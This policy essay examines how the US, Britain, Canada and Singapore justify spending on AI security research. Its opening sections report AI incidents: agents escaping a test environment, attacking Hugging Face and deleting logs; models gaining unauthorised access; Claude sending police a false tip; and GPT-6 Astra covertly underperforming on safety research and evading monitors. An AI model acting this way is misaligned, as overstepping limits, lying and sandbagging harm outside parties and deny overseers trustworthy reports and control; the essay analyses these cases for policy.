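In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on its models when some of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the incident and published its findings in August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. Some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

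OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar incident.

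The break-in strongly supports the first premise of the security argument, that nobody can reliably predict how advanced AI will behave. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before a security alarm on 27 June, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The staff on duty traced the alarm to the agents but decided the test could continue. Some of the harm was therefore foreseeable, and paying more attention to known warnings might have prevented it.

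The incident moderately supports the second premise, that unpredictable systems endanger the state. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, but the victim was a company, and no public service failed. Extending the danger to a water supply or a hospital requires a modest inference, since agents that can get into one organisation's computers may well be able to get into another's.

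The incident less clearly supports the third premise, that firms will not pay for enough of the research. OpenAI responded by isolating its models better and tightening their internet access, which is ordinary security work that a company can pay for itself. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, which gave it plenty of reason to pay. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If such suits succeed, liability could lead firms to pay for some of the research that advocates of public funding want grants to cover.

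The cause of the incident makes a stronger case for public research. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting results in unintended ways, including by copying an answer they were supposed to work out. This may have taught them to look for ways around obstacles. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Isolating the test environment protects other organisations from OpenAI's models, but a training method that doesn't teach models to behave this way would be a public good.

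The order would probably not have prevented the attack. Two models were involved, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so there was no release date to count back 30 days from. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini reports that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. The model was still involved in the attack later that month. Officials may have examined it with safeguards that the July tests lacked, which would show how much a model's behaviour depends on its circumstances.

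### Claude on government websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one incident Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description.

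These incidents come closest to the second premise because they affected the state directly, but the harm was slight. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police had marked the tip as spam. If an officer had believed the false tip, it could have wasted investigators' time or led them to the wrong person. If many agents sent false tips, the police might have to ignore a channel that real witnesses use. That worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far.

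Haiku is the smallest and cheapest of Anthropic's main models, and version 4.5 was a year old, so a test designed to pick out the models best at hacking would almost certainly not have selected it. Inventing a witness statement takes very little hacking ability, so even a classified threshold that the NSA had chosen well would be poorly suited to catching this kind of failure.

As for the third premise, IANS reports that Anthropic restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing. Tests with less access to the real internet are less realistic, so the restriction suggests that firms will accept some disadvantage to contain their models after an embarrassment. But the police department learned of the false tip only about two months after it arrived, and a company has less incentive to look for harm that the victims haven't noticed.

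### A model that quietly did worse

In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as improving AI's capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. It did not tell anyone that it was doing less. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

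OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, sound dubious out of context, and the company thought Astra would have been right to refuse many of them openly. But Astra appeared to cooperate, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap had grown during training, but the company could not find the exact cause.

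This is the strongest support for the first premise. No disconnected alarm or open network connection explains it, and OpenAI could not say why it happened, even though it could inspect the model and its training. The direct support for the second premise is weak, because the model harmed nobody outside the company. The indirect danger is more serious, because Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded, plans to have AI systems do much of its alignment research. If such a system quietly does poor work, researchers could abandon a good method because it seemed to fail, or trust a safeguard that the AI had never properly tested.

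The case counts somewhat against the third premise, because OpenAI paid to find the problem itself and then published it. A developer that uses its models for research has a strong reason to want them to work hard. But outsiders would have had little chance of finding the problem without OpenAI's help, and they can't know how many similar results other developers have kept private.

It also exposes an assumption behind the NSA's test, that the model performs as well as it can. Astra's shortfall was in safety research, and OpenAI did not report a shortfall in cyber tests. But if a model can hold back without its developer noticing, a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, so even a capability test has to account for the model's behaviour.

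METR has proposed a remedy focused on behaviour. According to The Decoder, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth to find the motives behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them. Aviation investigators learn from crashes in much the same way. The method can only explain failures after they occur, so it works best while the failures are still small.

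### From private measures to bills in Congress

The White House first responded to the July break-ins by working with companies on safety measures that it did not disclose. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". In June the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. OpenAI got close cooperation before a release, while Google said it had made a model available to the government early. The lawmakers' criticism had merit, because the three developers had different experiences within two months and none could have predicted its treatment from a published rule.

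Congress did little at first. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a late-September meeting where Trump hosted the heads of Nvidia, Meta and other companies, and House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The Washington Examiner reports that on 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge continued the June order's approach. That month, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found investors and company founders in San Francisco delighted with the government's hands-off approach. But IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosures about government websites also prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems.

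By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, the kind of licensing that Trump had ruled out. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, does the most to address AI misbehaviour. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see research models that never reach the market. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended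 actions against others, which would give Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI. Under the draft, the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, which is a long time given how much changed between June and December 2026.

### Does a security argument block regulation?

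In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security leads governments to give up safety rules. Officials come to believe that rules slow companies down, that slower companies will lose the race to a rival country, and that losing is the greatest danger. Each country removes safeguards because it fears the others will, and all become less safe.

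Suppose two countries each score 10 while both regulate. A country that deregulates takes 5 points from its rival, but the extra accidents lower both countries' scores by 2. If only one deregulates, it rises to 13 and its rival falls to 3. Each country does better by deregulating whatever the other does, so both deregulate. Their gains then cancel out, and the two sets of accidents lower each score by 4, to 6.

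Abiri thinks the lead is worth much less than officials suppose, because AI capabilities spread so quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from about 9% to 2% in 13 months. If the lead in the example is worth only 1, a country that deregulates alone drops to 9, and the temptation to do so disappears. Abiri adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Like Khlaaf and West, he thinks technology firms use the story of a race to escape oversight. The disagreement therefore depends on how long a lead lasts and what a country can do with it. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could be worth a great deal, and Abiri's argument would be weaker.

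The history of the June order fits Abiri's account well. Trump began the order by praising an American industry that his government refused to stifle with "overly burdensome regulation". After executives objected, the 90-day period became 30 days and mandatory testing became voluntary. In November, even after the incidents, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

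But the order also counts against Abiri, because the administration adopted testing at all. Trump initially favoured light regulation, and A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate in which national security was the argument for doing more. Supporters of the security framing can reply to Abiri that the government accepted testing before release because of security concerns, and would never have accepted it for the sake of fairness or consumer protection.

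The reply is right about this administration but too strong as a general claim. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the Biden White House had already obtained voluntary promises from leading developers in 2023 to test their systems before release. President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order covered a much wider range of harms than Trump's, although the requirement to share results relied on a defence law. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The broader framing had therefore led to some testing, but this was lost when the government changed. The security framing may last longer, since both parties care about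 foreign hackers, but it led to a narrower test.

The export controls are the hardest fact for Abiri to explain. The government blocked the sale of two models in the name of security, a more drastic intervention than most licensing systems would allow. But it avoided regulating by public rules, under which a developer knows the standard in advance and can challenge a decision that departs from it. Companies may still come to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of it could find it harder to win government contracts or gain early access to other firms' models.

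The bills in Congress would replace some of this discretion with law and give the work to a regulator in a civilian department, while the June order relies on an intelligence agency. They show that politicians still propose strict rules when there is a national security argument. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause also covers harm that the NSA's test was not meant to find. But Abiri's prediction is about what governments enact, and the president would still have to sign a bill that requires approval before release. He shortened the testing period because he disliked the longer one.

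## Britain's budget and warnings of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the British government changed its argument for spending on AI security and increased the funding. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July, and his chancellor, John Healey, was due to present his first Budget on 28 October. On 24 October, ministers set out their plans in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). They wrote that the economic opportunities from AI "will only be realised if" infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

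### Growth that depends on defence

In 2025 the government argued that people and firms held back from AI because they didn't trust it, and that safety research would change their minds. In the new argument, attackers are the obstacle to growth. Suppose a hospital has an AI scheduling system that never makes a serious mistake, and the staff trust it completely. Alignment research on that system would not stop criminals from using a different AI model to break into the hospital's network and lock its records, and the system would be useless until someone restored them.

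Firms have profited from computers for decades despite regular cyberattacks, so "only if" is too strong if taken literally. More plausibly, attacks reduce the gains from AI, and a bad enough one could cancel several years of them.

Ministers continued to make the trust argument. HM Treasury also predicted that the package would give investors confidence and "help drive adoption". In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that Britain would capture the opportunity only if people adopted AI with trust. Growth therefore depends on both trust and strong defences. Trust can make those defences more important, because attackers have more targets when people use AI everywhere.

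*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Treasury cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. A committee of MPs calculated that the top of that range would mean up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The same calculation gives about £12 billion and £120 billion for the bottom of the range. These figures don't show how much of the gain Britain would lose without the security spending.

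### Where the money goes

The October announcement had four security items totalling £415 million. The largest was £165 million for biosecurity, with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. AISI received an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. A National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend computer networks, received £60 million. The last £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

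Koopman reports two more items from Budget day. A National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Hospitals, schools, councils and other public services will get £24 million for cyber security.

| Item | Amount | Share of the total | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 34% | Misuse, and natural outbreaks |
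| AISI | £120 million | 25% | Misuse, misbehaviour and loss of control |
| Centre for finding weaknesses | £70 million | 15% | Misuse |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 13% | Misuse |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | 8% | Misbehaviour |
| Cyber security of public services | £24 million | 5% | Misuse |
| Total | £479 million | 100% | |

AISI's share is 29% of the original £415 million and 25% of the longer list. Research on predictable behaviour can get no more than that, and probably gets much less, because AISI also tests whether models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If half of AISI's new money went to alignment, control and related work, that would be about 13% of the longer list. The new unit will also deal with misbehaviour by AI agents, but mostly after it has happened. Even counting all of the unit's money and all of AISI's, two thirds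 of the total would go elsewhere, chiefly to defence against misuse.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office later said the Budget had provided "another £500 million" for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of public services such as hospitals. Rounding or a new cyber training centre in Manchester could explain the difference from £479 million. The description leaves out biosecurity, but without it the listed items total only £314 million, so the £500 million probably includes it. If so, less of the money goes to testing AI than a reader would suppose.

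Some headlines gave even larger totals. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, also counted support for British AI companies, chip design and research on jobs. Koopman, who put the total above £700 million, also counted the support for companies. AISI gets about 17% of £700 million.

### Is most of the money aimed at the wrong danger?

*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, gives as background to the package a series of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. One objection to the breakdown is that most of the money is for stopping people who use AI to cause harm, although nobody had told those models to attack anyone. The concern had also reached Parliament by September, when Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what the break-in at Hugging Face meant for Britain's safety framework and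 whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The government can reply that misuse was the more urgent problem. Stan reports that in the week before the announcement, newly discovered software flaws forced government websites across Europe offline, and that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of Britain's public sector. Repairing such flaws helps keep out both AI agents sent by criminals and those that escape from tests. A government can also start repairing old software at once, whereas alignment research is short of experienced people as well as money.

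This is a good case for spending on cyber defence but a weaker one for the balance of the package. Cyber defence will not stop a benefits assistant from giving a claimant the wrong answer, or help a developer check whether a new model has the intended aims. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives examples of harm that occurs without an attacker, such as systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee said the government had taken important steps on national security but found that it had concentrated on growth, and that people harmed by AI in other ways could be left without redress.

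The new defences will themselves depend on predictable AI. Suppose an agent guarding hospital networks reviews 100,000 alerts a day and wrongly cuts off a connection in one case out of 10,000. Ten times a day, a doctor would lose access to a patient's scans. Requiring a person to approve each disconnection would reduce mistakes, but a fast attack may succeed while the agent waits. Stan points out that the Treasury did not say how far the tools would act without human oversight.

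### The letter from AISI

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about a different danger (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

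The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. Nobody knows how far the process will go. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI would build more capable AI without human involvement. The directors concluded that on the current course, "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they remained "highly uncertain".

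Faster development could defeat oversight even if evaluators were as good as ever. Suppose AISI needs four months to examine a model thoroughly. If a developer replaces its model once a year, AISI's findings describe the current model for eight months out of twelve. If AI cuts the interval to three months, every report describes a model that the developer has already replaced. AISI could hire more people or automate its tests, but with automated tests it would also have to check whether the AI doing the testing is reliable.

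The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another part of the letter, in which the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This assessment, from a government body that has tested many of these systems, supports the first premise of the security argument, that nobody can reliably predict how advanced AI will behave. The directors did not predict that the techniques will fail.

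Burnham sounded more certain than his advisers. He told MPs that AI improving itself without human involvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes that remark to the letter, but Byrne's transcript shows it as Burnham's own comment between the two passages. The Prime Minister's Office then quoted him as saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". A government can reasonably act on an uncertain danger if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. But the public should know that AISI was uncertain, particularly if the government wants people to believe its next warning.

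The letter also strengthens the objection to the October package. If oversight is falling behind, research on alignment and control deserves a larger share of the money than it had when ministers were focused mainly on attacks. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million from the Budget and £200 million from the previous spending review, but announced no new money for that research.

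### Four guardrails and a summit

Burnham instead proposed an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the members to accept four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
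3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail, which combines alignment with control, comes closest to a demand for predictable behaviour and is the hardest to keep. According to AISI's letter, nobody can show that today's methods will work on much more capable systems, so a government could sign the agreement in good faith and still have no way to carry it out unless research provides one.

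Governments could adopt the second and third much sooner. Aviation authorities already collect reports of near misses, and AI developers could report theirs without first solving alignment. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies, which would let them examine models that never go on sale.

The fourth guardrail is about misuse, and it could divide the G20. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. That is hard to reconcile with open models, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. China, a G20 member, may see this guardrail as a restriction aimed at its industry.

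The timetable is slow compared with the danger Burnham described. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and he admitted that the world couldn't wait until then to act. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It will deal with both the opportunities and the risks, so the same ministers will have to decide between them when they conflict.

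### The attack on the benefits department

Four days before Burnham's appearance, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, took its online services down after a security incident, though payments continued. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reports that the government confirmed the attack was deliberate.

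Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it, according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). Downing Street made only the weaker claim. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the attack.

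Either would be misuse if a person had started it, and research on predictable behaviour helps only partly against misuse. The attack is therefore good evidence for spending on cyber defence and for the fourth guardrail, but it provides little evidence about whether people are losing control of AI systems.

Burnham nevertheless used it in his case for control. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, placing the figure between AISI's warning about oversight and his own call for humans to remain in charge. Some of the rise may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. Martin also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had stressed that such attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness.

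The best argument for linking the two dangers is that both grow as AI becomes more capable. A model that can break into a government department for a criminal might also do so without being asked. But the two dangers need different remedies, and a minister who cites the first to justify action on the second makes it easier to spend the money on the wrong remedy.

The attack also exposed a gap in the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours but does not cover public bodies like the DWP. The Prime Minister's Office promised only an amendment that commits the government to review whether such bodies should follow the same rules.

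Public warnings may reduce the trust in AI that ministers are partly relying on for growth. Two days after Burnham's appearance, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks, as Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* People who take that advice may also become more cautious about letting AI handle their money. If the danger is real, that caution is sensible, and a government shouldn't try to remove it with reassurance.

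### Ten gaps

MPs had already asked for more than principles. In October the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, began an inquiry, taking evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November and identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Burnham's proposals correspond to some of them.

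| Gap the MPs identified | Nearest match in the guardrails or the Budget |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | No direct match |
| No legal power to get access to models | Voluntary evaluations by AISI |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Third guardrail |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | First guardrail, in general terms |
| No required evidence of safety before release | Third guardrail, in part |
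| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Second guardrail |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | First guardrail, but with no legal power |
| Weak safeguards for releases that can't be reversed | Fourth guardrail, in part |
| Weak liability and redress | Consultation in 2027 on liability for cyber breaches |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No direct match |

The missing definition of acceptable risk affects most of the others. If AISI finds that a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a practice network, officials can't tell from that number alone whether to allow the model's release, because somebody first has to decide how much risk is too much. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it, much as Starr thought society's representatives should set the limits for nuclear power.

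The committee proposed using five approaches together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm best suits unpredictable systems, because Parliament would not have to list every possible failure in advance. But courts would still need a standard for deciding whether a developer had done enough.

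Like ministers, the committee assumed that Britain won't use AI widely unless people trust it, but it used this premise to argue for regulation. It said recent incidents, in which agents escaped from tests and got into government systems, had damaged trust. It also thought Britain could earn money directly from safety work by exporting its expertise in testing AI.

AISI can spend its extra £120 million on better tests, but cooperation is voluntary, so companies can still withhold their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had also redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

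As part of the new programme, OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting into it. In her September letter, Onwurah complained of a clear conflict of interest at ARIA, a public body that funds AI research, because its chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining in post. Neither arrangement proves that a company has influenced a decision, but both make it more important that access to models does not depend on companies' goodwill.

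Burnham's evidence on 30 November is the closest the government has come to answering the committee. He told Byrne that the guardrails should be "the start of a conversation", and that people in the leading companies had said intervention was needed. Byrne welcomed the principles, which he thought echoed the committee's own. But Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, while the committee wanted powers that would apply to companies that refused.

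### What Britain can do alone

The committee acknowledged that firms in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It was particularly worried about Chinese open models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Barker also doubted whether Burnham's timetable would hold, given how much had changed in his first four months in office.

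Burnham answered that Britain has influence as a convener. He said it had no monopoly on wisdom, but called AISI "a global asset" and offered its expertise to other countries. The previous technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had taken a narrower approach in April. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she planned to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and said many governments had become interested in AISI after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

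Middle powers could agree more easily, but they don't govern the companies that build most frontier models. The G20 includes both the US and China, and either could block a strict agreement. Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump, perhaps to make the idea easier for Washington to accept. But Trump had told foreign leaders days earlier that the US opposed robust regulation.

Britain has more power over its own market. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to report serious incidents and give AISI access, without waiting for the G20. Some developers might respond by keeping their newest models out of the country, and British firms would then lose part of the growth ministers hope for. Others might comply because the tests would cost them less than losing British customers. Neither response would protect a British hospital from an agent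 that someone runs abroad, so the government would still need to pay for cyber defence.

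## How Canada, Singapore and China justify the same spending

The British and American governments both used the security argument, though they feared different things. Canada and Singapore also fund research on making AI predictable, but they justify it mainly on grounds of trust and trade. Chinese officials use one word for both safety and security. If a government can pay for this research without putting security first, the case for it is stronger than the British and American debates suggest.

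### Canada: people won't use what they don't trust

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Cam Linke, who runs one of the country's three national AI institutes, predicted in CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the research would make Canada "the top destination for secure AI adoption" and attract investment from around the world. The safety institute is part of the innovation ministry, while its British counterpart is now in the Cabinet Office and works with the defence laboratory.

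CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's $27 million research programme (about £14 million; Canadian sums are in Canadian dollars). Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors chose to start with known and emerging risks. They postponed work on the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. That possibility is close to the danger Irving put first when Britain launched its fund.

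The first ten projects received $100,000 each. According to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, one team would build a tool to detect foreign interference, and another would try to stop models memorising private information from their training data. Yoshua Bengio leads a project on the hidden reasons behind a language model's decisions. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan because of the applicant's postcode but give income as the reason. If the bank could see the real reason, it could predict which other applicants the model would wrongly reject.

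CIFAR awarded $2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026), about 9% of the programme's money. In March 2026 it added eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, worth just over $1 million in total (Davidson, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, 2026). It also pays for four projects in the British fund.

When Canada joined that fund, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he wanted AI to be reliable as well as powerful (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). By February 2026 he was linking the research to the country's long-term economic resilience, according to Brooks.

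Canada's government gave its fullest reasons in June 2026, in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Ministers wrote that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and that "to use it, they need to trust it." They called safety the most fundamental form of trust. An international survey had ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity. Only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and the government wants to raise that to 60% by 2034.

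The same document reports that 78% of firms that don't use AI told Statistics Canada they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. Research into how models reason won't persuade a firm with no use for AI to buy it. The government called this a "translation problem" and proposed practical help, which suggests that ministers don't expect safety research alone to increase adoption.

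The strategy also includes the security argument, but as a secondary reason. Two of its six actions for making Canadian AI safe and trustworthy are about security. The government will work with frontier AI companies and allies to protect critical systems from "cyber and national security threats", and with the police and intelligence agencies on fraud and cyber defence. The other four actions include a certificate for trustworthy AI products and $50 million to expand the Canadian institute.

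That $50 million is about 2% of the $2.3 billion total reported in CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close ‘adoption gap’* (2026). Some of the money may not be new, since Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) reported that the strategy combined new measures with ones already announced. If trust is "the north star of this strategy", as ministers wrote, and safety is the most fundamental form of trust, 2% is a modest share for the institute responsible for studying safety. Ministers could reply that privacy and online safety laws also build trust and cost much less than research.

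Critics doubted the government's approach to winning trust. Ron Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital threats to human rights. He refused to take part in Solomon's 30-day consultation because he didn't want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes" (Citizen Lab, *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, 2026). He wanted much more openness from AI companies and stronger privacy laws.

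The strategy partly answers him. Ministers promised to put a fundamental right to privacy into law and to publish more about how AI models perform in tests. But much of what they wrote about transparency concerns labels on AI-generated content, which don't show how a company trained its model. Darpan Magazine (2026) found the whole plan "light on timelines and details", so it will be some time before anyone can judge whether the promises were enough.

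### Singapore: safety as a selling point

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, made the same trust argument at a United Nations meeting on AI governance, saying that "people will not use a technology they do not trust" (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). Her second economic argument, which Canadian officials only touch on, is that Singapore can't outspend the largest countries on AI, so it will compete by being a place where companies can rely on the technology and on the people who oversee it. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition".

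Suppose a bank is choosing whether to build an AI lending centre in Singapore or a rival city. The rival city would save it S$3 million a year. But a scandal could force the bank to shut the system down, at a cost of S$50 million, and the bank thinks the chance of this in any year is 10% in the rival city and 2% in Singapore. The expected loss is therefore S$5 million a year in the rival city and S$1 million in Singapore. Singapore's extra safety is worth S$4 million a year, more than the S$3 million saving, so the bank chooses Singapore.

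This argument can hold even if trust never leads anyone to use more AI, because Singapore gains when a company moves there from elsewhere. Its weakness is that Singapore's advantage shrinks when rivals become safer. If the rival city cuts its risk to 5%, Singapore's extra safety is worth only S$1.5 million, and the bank chooses the cheaper city.

Publishing research helps rivals do that, and in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, Teo (2026) said she wanted discoveries from the country's new research centres to be shared openly. The commercial case is therefore stronger for things that stay in Singapore, such as experienced regulators and a scheme, announced by Teo in May 2026, to accredit independent AI testers. Research supports that case indirectly by training the people who regulate and test AI.

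The Singapore AI Safety Institute consists of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University and a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The centre has a S$50 million grant (about £29 million) that began in October 2022 (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *About Us*). The government originally announced the money for subjects such as privacy, data sharing and digital identity (EDB, *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*). It made that decision before ChatGPT appeared, so not all of the S$50 million should count as spending on AI safety.

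The institute now tests whether models work as well in other languages as in English. It worked with South Korea's institute to check whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's to test whether AI models that grade other models' answers grade consistently across languages. It also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI.

Singapore has promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, but the share for responsible AI is hard to trace. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), from Teo's ministry, lists responsible AI as one of four priorities for fundamental research, which shares the money with applied research and training. Dividing the money equally among those three areas, and then among the four priorities, would give responsible AI about S$83 million, but there is no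 reason to assume equal shares. When Teo outlined the plan's research priorities in a speech that January, she gave half a sentence to responsible AI and several paragraphs to reducing AI's energy and water use.

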